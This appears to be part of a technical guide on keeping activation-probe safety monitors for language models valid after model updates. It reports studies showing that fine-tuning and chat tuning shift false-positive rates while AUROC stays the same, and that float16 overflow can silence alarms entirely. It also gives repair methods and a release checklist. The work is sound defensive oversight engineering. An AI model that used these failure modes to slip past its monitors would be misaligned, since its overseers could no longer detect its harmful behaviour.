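In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) ran a broader test on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, mainly using two kinds of update, quantisation and LoRA. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, which developers can later merge into the model. QLoRA applies LoRA to a quantised model.

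Duan set three criteria before the full experiment:

- A probe is eligible if its AUROC before the update is at least 0.75.
- A large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05.
- An operational failure is an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

| Update | Cases | Median AUROC change | Large drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 4- and 8-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
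| Other quantisation of weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Merging the added weights into the model made almost no difference, so the damage comes from the training, not from how the software serves the model. The 2,520 cases are weaker evidence than they seem because they come from only 21 updated models, each tested with four properties, six layers and five versions of every probe.

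The monitored property mattered a great deal:

| Property | Median AUROC before | Large drops | Operational failures | Median change in detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | 57.1% | 28.4% | −6.7 points |
| Harmful request | 0.946 | 35.9% | 4.3% | −10.0 points |
| High-stakes situation | 0.983 | 21.0% | 4.0% | −11.7 points |
| Refusal | 0.993 | 7.9% | 0% | −3.3 points |

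A third of these cases are quantised models, which hardly ever had large drops. Among fine-tuned models, at least 82% of the probes for personal information had a large drop. Those probes also started closest to the 0.70 line. Duan suggests that such a narrow property may lie along directions with little variance, which fine-tuning easily shifts. Some of the fine-tuning also trained the models to remove personal information, which may have changed what the probe reads.

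AUROC can understate how much a probe has degraded, as the last column shows. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 AUROC but almost 12 points of detection at 1% FPR.

The refusal probes' stability may not generalise. Their labels mark whether a prompt from the XSTest collection is unsafe, not whether the model refuses it. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, ordinary probes trained on the same collection lost an average of 4.8 to 8.1 AUROC points after Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned on refusals.

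The information a probe uses usually survives fine-tuning. Duan retrained probes on the fine-tuned models' activations in 42 cases, and the retrained probes recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC.

### The false-positive rate moves while AUROC stands still

Duan did not measure how many false alarms the old threshold gives after an update. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, did. They trained probes for harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then scored the same prompts with the updated model. Their main results cover 18 test cases from 16 updates of public models with up to 9 billion parameters. Seven of the cases are in the table. The FPR ratio is the rate after the update divided by the rate before it, averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts:

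| Update | FPR ratio | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first fine-tuned version | 5.9 | 71% | 90% | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
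| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| Tulu-3-8B, preference training | 0.8 | 83% | 78% | 0.987 | 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the Mistral base-to-chat update, the average false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On the service with a million requests a day, that would raise false alarms from about 10,000 to 151,000 a day. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any of the 18 cases. None of the cases met Duan's criteria for a large drop or an operational failure.

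Across the 18 cases, the FPR at least doubled in ten, fell to half or less in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. Detection rose in all ten cases where the FPR at least doubled, because harmful scores had moved up too. A team that looked only at detection would think the update had improved the monitor. The v0.1-to-v0.2 update failed more dangerously because the monitor lost half of its detections while false alarms nearly disappeared, and an operator might welcome the drop in alerts.

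The study doesn't establish which kinds of update are worst. Eight of the ten increases came from nine cases that started from base models, in which the chat models received raw prompts without their usual template. The other nine cases mostly involved chat models with their templates, and FPR changed by a factor of two in only three of them. In three of these nine, the input format changed along with the weights. The choice of token also mattered. With last-token probes, which also used a newly chosen layer, FPR doubled in none of these nine cases and fell to half or less in two others.

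In a separate experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety examples. After only 25 training steps, the false positive rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times with the safety data. After 100 steps on the safety data, it was lower, at about 10 times the target. These are single training runs, so the exact figures could differ in a repeat.

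The angle between the shift and the probe would have been misleading here too. At layer 12, the safety training moved the average harmless activation in a direction almost perpendicular to the probe's (87.7°). But the shift was 51 units long, where a unit is one standard deviation of a coordinate, so it moved the activation about 2.1 units along the probe. The Alpaca shift was 29 units long and moved it about 0.04 units along the probe.

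### A model with two numbers

Shire and Kim explain most of these changes with the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The threshold for a 1% FPR is then 2.326. If an update raises the mean to 0.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the threshold is only

(2.326 − 0.5)/1.2 = 1.52

standard deviations above the new mean, and 6.4% of harmless prompts score higher than that. The shift alone would give 3.4%, and the wider spread alone 2.6%.

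If the update shifts and stretches the harmful scores in the same way, the AUROC doesn't change at all.

An update raises the false-positive rate (FPR) by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. The same update changes a 5% FPR to 17%, or 3.4 times the target, and a 0.1% FPR to 1.5%, or 15 times the target. Monitors for rare harms need very low FPRs, so they are affected most. In Shire and Kim's data, the FPR at least doubled in ten cases with a 1% target but in only five with a 5% target.

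To test the model on real scores, Shire and Kim moved each old score x to

μ₁ + (x − μ₀)σ₁/σ₀

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are those after it. They then counted how many moved scores passed the threshold. In 63 new cases, each one update at one layer, the result was within a factor of 1.5 of the real FPR change 90.5% of the time. That includes many cases where little happened. In the 22 whose rate moved by more than a factor of 1.5, the model was that close in 77%, compared with 41% for a shift without a change in spread.

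### Checking for damage without new labels

The same two numbers give a quick check after an update. The team runs its stored harmless prompts through the new model and calculates

G = tail((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / tail((T − μ₀)/σ₀)

where T is the threshold and tail(x) is the share of a standard bell curve above x. In the worked example, G is 6.4. Shire and Kim raise a flag if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

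They tried this on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, about two thirds of them damaged, meaning that the real FPR had at least doubled or fallen to half or less:

| Check | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or is below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated rate, G | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count of prompts above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
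| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The general test (Kolmogorov–Smirnov) also reacts to harmless changes, so engineers using it would investigate many false alarms. Overall similarity between the old and new activations is not a good guide either. In the Llama-3 to Llama-3.1 update, it never fell below 0.993 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the update tripled the false positive rate.

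Counting is the more direct method, but at 1% it depends on very few prompts. If the true FPR is 1%, a fresh sample of 1,000 harmless prompts will have between 4 and 17 above the threshold about 95% of the time. G is less noisy because it uses all 1,000 scores, but it assumes they follow a bell curve, which may fit poorly in the tail. One pass through the model is enough for both methods, so a team may as well use both.

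### What each repair restores

**Resetting the threshold.** The team scores the stored harmless prompts with the new model and picks a new threshold from those scores. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim tried this, the average FPR returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. The reset doesn't change how the monitor ranks prompts, so it can't recover lost detection. In the Mistral base-to-chat case, detection at 1% FPR was 35% after the reset, down from 40% before the update.

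The prompts have to resemble the monitor's real traffic. Using unlabelled live traffic is riskier, even if the team compensates for the harmful requests in it. Shire and Kim set the new threshold at the same percentile of the new scores as the old threshold had been of the old scores. This worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When the share rose to 5%, the new threshold was much too high, and the false positive rate fell to between 12% and 31% of its target.

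**Re-estimating the standardisation.** Many probes standardise each coordinate first, so one option is to update only the stored averages and standard deviations. This worked fairly well when they were re-estimated on a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts, giving 1.0 to 1.7 times the target FPR. When they were re-estimated on live traffic that was 99% harmless, the FPR was 5 to 24 times the target, and in eight of nine cases that was worse than leaving the probe unchanged. The cause is that the averages depend on the proportion of harmful prompts. Suppose harmless prompts average −1 in some coordinate and harmful ones +1. The overall average is then 0 in a balanced training set but −0.98 in live traffic. Subtracting −0.98 moves harmless prompts to about 0, halfway towards the harmful class.

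A team can realign the activations by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fitting a matrix A that maps new activations back to the old ones. The unchanged probe then scores Ah instead of the new activation h. In Duan's tests, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half of its lost AUROC or got back above 0.70. For personal information, AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, about the same as before the updates.

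Realignment is much less reliable for the false-positive rate (FPR). Shire and Kim fitted one map with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) and another that could only rotate or reflect the activations. Across three groups of nine updates, the FPR missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with the ridge map and in 13 with the other map. Small errors in a map are enough to cause such misses. For example, a map that shrinks the spread of the scores by 10% keeps their order but changes a 1% FPR to 0.5%.

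Refitting the probe with new labels can restore its ranking after fine-tuning has damaged it, as in Duan's 42 cases. Refitting gains little where the ranking survived. In Shire and Kim's tests, it changed AUROC by a median of only 0.002. Either way, a refitted probe scores on a new scale, so it needs a new threshold.

**Relative representations.** This approach has to be in place before the update. The probe reads how far an activation lies from a fixed set of k example texts, called anchors, instead of reading its coordinates. For an activation h and an anchor activation a, the distance is their angle,

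arccos[(h·a)/(‖h‖‖a‖)]

The probe's input is the list of k angles, which has the same length for any model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* compares several versions after fine-tuning on refusals. The table gives the range of average AUROC losses, in points:

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one layer | 8.0 to 9.8 | 4.8 to 8.1 |
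| Anchored, one layer | 4.0 to 7.4 | 6.5 to 13.0 |
| Anchored, six layers together | 3.3 to 4.2 | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The six-layer version still worked well after the model changed, but it wasn't compared with an ordinary probe that reads six layers together. With one layer, anchoring helped on the smaller model and mostly hurt on the larger one. Much of the six-layer version's benefit may therefore come from the extra layers. Recalculating the anchors with the updated model didn't reliably help.

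An anchored probe can even transfer to an unrelated model, but results are mixed. A transferred probe that predicts whether a math solution will be correct had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, about chance, while one trained on that model reached 0.79. Losses were larger at low false-positive rates (FPRs). In one safety test, changing the model cut AUROC from 0.998 to 0.890 and detection at 10% FPR from 99.5% to 76%. The update tests measured only AUROC, so nobody yet knows whether anchors help an old threshold stay valid.

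| Repair | Ranking | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the threshold | Unchanged | Restored |
| Realign the activations | Usually restored | Often still wrong |
| Refit the probe | Usually restored | Needs a new threshold |
| Relative representations | Loses less | Untested after updates |

Of these methods, only resetting the threshold reliably restores the false-positive rate, so a team that realigns or refits should still reset the threshold afterwards.

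### The same model can give different numbers

The same input can produce different activations even when the weights haven't changed. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests they handle at once (the batch size).

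Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect on probes for film-review sentiment and spam in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri varied the batch size and the number format and compared the verdicts one by one:

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts that changed | Same generated text | Different generated text | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | – | – | 0.04 points |
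| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

Rounding hardly matters for a fixed text, but it can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and the probe is then applied to different text. With the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size made the output diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

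Most of this doesn't show up in accuracy because changes in the two directions cancel out. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points, and detection at 1% FPR by at most 0.34. Changing the hardware seems about as harmless for prompts. When Shire and Kim ran one model on two types of graphics processor, the FPR changed by no more than 0.3% of its value at any layer. But Khatri's two tasks are easy, and a safety probe with more cases near its threshold could be affected more.

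An alarm can be hard to reproduce because rerunning a flagged conversation may produce a different reply and a different score. Investigators can avoid this by saving the generated tokens and running the model on exactly those tokens.

One number format, float16, failed altogether. It can't represent values above 65,504, so Gemma-3-4B's activations overflowed, and every value Khatri recorded at the three deeper layers was "not a number" (NaN). In most programming languages, checking whether NaN exceeds a threshold returns false, so a monitor would never raise an alarm.

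### Rechecking a PCA basis

A PCA dashboard takes three things from the old model: the mean it subtracts, the directions it plots, and the limits for its distance measures. Any of them can go out of date without the others. In Duan's PCA plots, the two classes still formed recognisable groups after an update, but the activations had moved away from their old position.

A shift like that can trigger the distance alarm on nearly every conversation without changing the plot. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates, unit variance and ten kept components, Q, the squared distance from the kept components, averaged 4,086 with a standard deviation of about 90. A limit of about 4,296 flags 1% of reference conversations. If an update moves all activations by 20 in a direction outside the kept components, the plot stays the same, but the average Q rises to 4,486 and about 97% of conversations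 exceed the limit. Subtracting the new model's mean fixes the problem.

To recheck the basis, the team should run the same reference conversations through the old and new models. The norms and massive activations come first, since a change in either can replace PC1. Next, the team fits new components v₁ to vₖ and compares the space they span with that of the old ones, u₁ to uₖ:

overlap = (1/k) Σᵢ Σⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)²

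The overlap between the old and new component spaces is 1 if they are identical. If they are unrelated, it averages k/d for k components in d dimensions, which is 0.002 for ten components in 4,096 dimensions. The fair baseline is the overlap between components fitted to two random halves of the old model's data. The team can also compare how much of the new model's variance each set of components explains. If the new components explain 61% and the old ones 60%, the old axes are still adequate, and the team only has to update the mean, the eigenvalues and the limits.

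If the overlap is clearly below the baseline, the dashboard needs new axes, and its old charts can't continue. Running stored conversations from earlier weeks through the new model and plotting them on the new axes gives a comparable history. Axis labels, such as "harmful" or "role-play", also need rechecking.

Dashboards that look for an activation's nearest neighbours need extra care. Khatri found that changing the batch size in bfloat16 left overall similarity at the last prompt token above 0.995, but the overlap between sets of ten nearest neighbours was only 0.95. At the 20th generated token, the overlap was 0.45, mostly because the text had diverged.

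### A routine for each release

Fine-tuning should always trigger the full routine. For quantisation alone, steps 1 to 4 are probably enough unless they find a problem. The team needs the full text of its stored prompts, because old scores or activations can't show how the new model will respond.

1. **Compare the set-up.** Check the tokeniser, chat template, default system prompt, start marker, layer numbering and number format. Stop if any activation is infinite or not a number.
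2. **Repeat the raw measurements.** Compare activation norms, massive activations and PC1's share of the variance with the values saved for the old model.
3. **Measure false alarms at the old threshold.** Score the stored harmless prompts, count those that would set off the alarm, and calculate G. Do this separately for important customer groups, because a rise in one can cancel a fall in another.
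4. **Measure detection and AUROC.** Score the stored harmful prompts at the old threshold as well. With 100 of them, a detection rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so only large changes will be visible.
5. **Repair the ranking if it has fallen.** Try realignment first, since it needs no labels. Refit the probe if that isn't enough, and repeat the checks for confounds and unfamiliar inputs, because a refitted probe may have learned something different.
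6. **Reset the threshold if the false-positive rate has moved, and after any repair in step 5.** Use harmless cases that played no part in the repair, at least 299 of them for a 1% limit with 95% confidence. Then measure the false-positive and detection rates on separate test cases. In a cascade, calibrate the final decision too.
7. **Recheck the dashboard.** Update the mean and limits, and refit the axes if the overlap has fallen.
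8. **Run the same conversations twice with different batch sizes.** Compare individual verdicts, once with the generated text held fixed and once with the model free to write a new reply.
9. **Watch the first days of live traffic.** Compare the alarm rate with the rate from step 6, and have reviewers read a sample of alarms and of cases just below the threshold. Add the confirmed harmless ones to the stored prompts for the next release.
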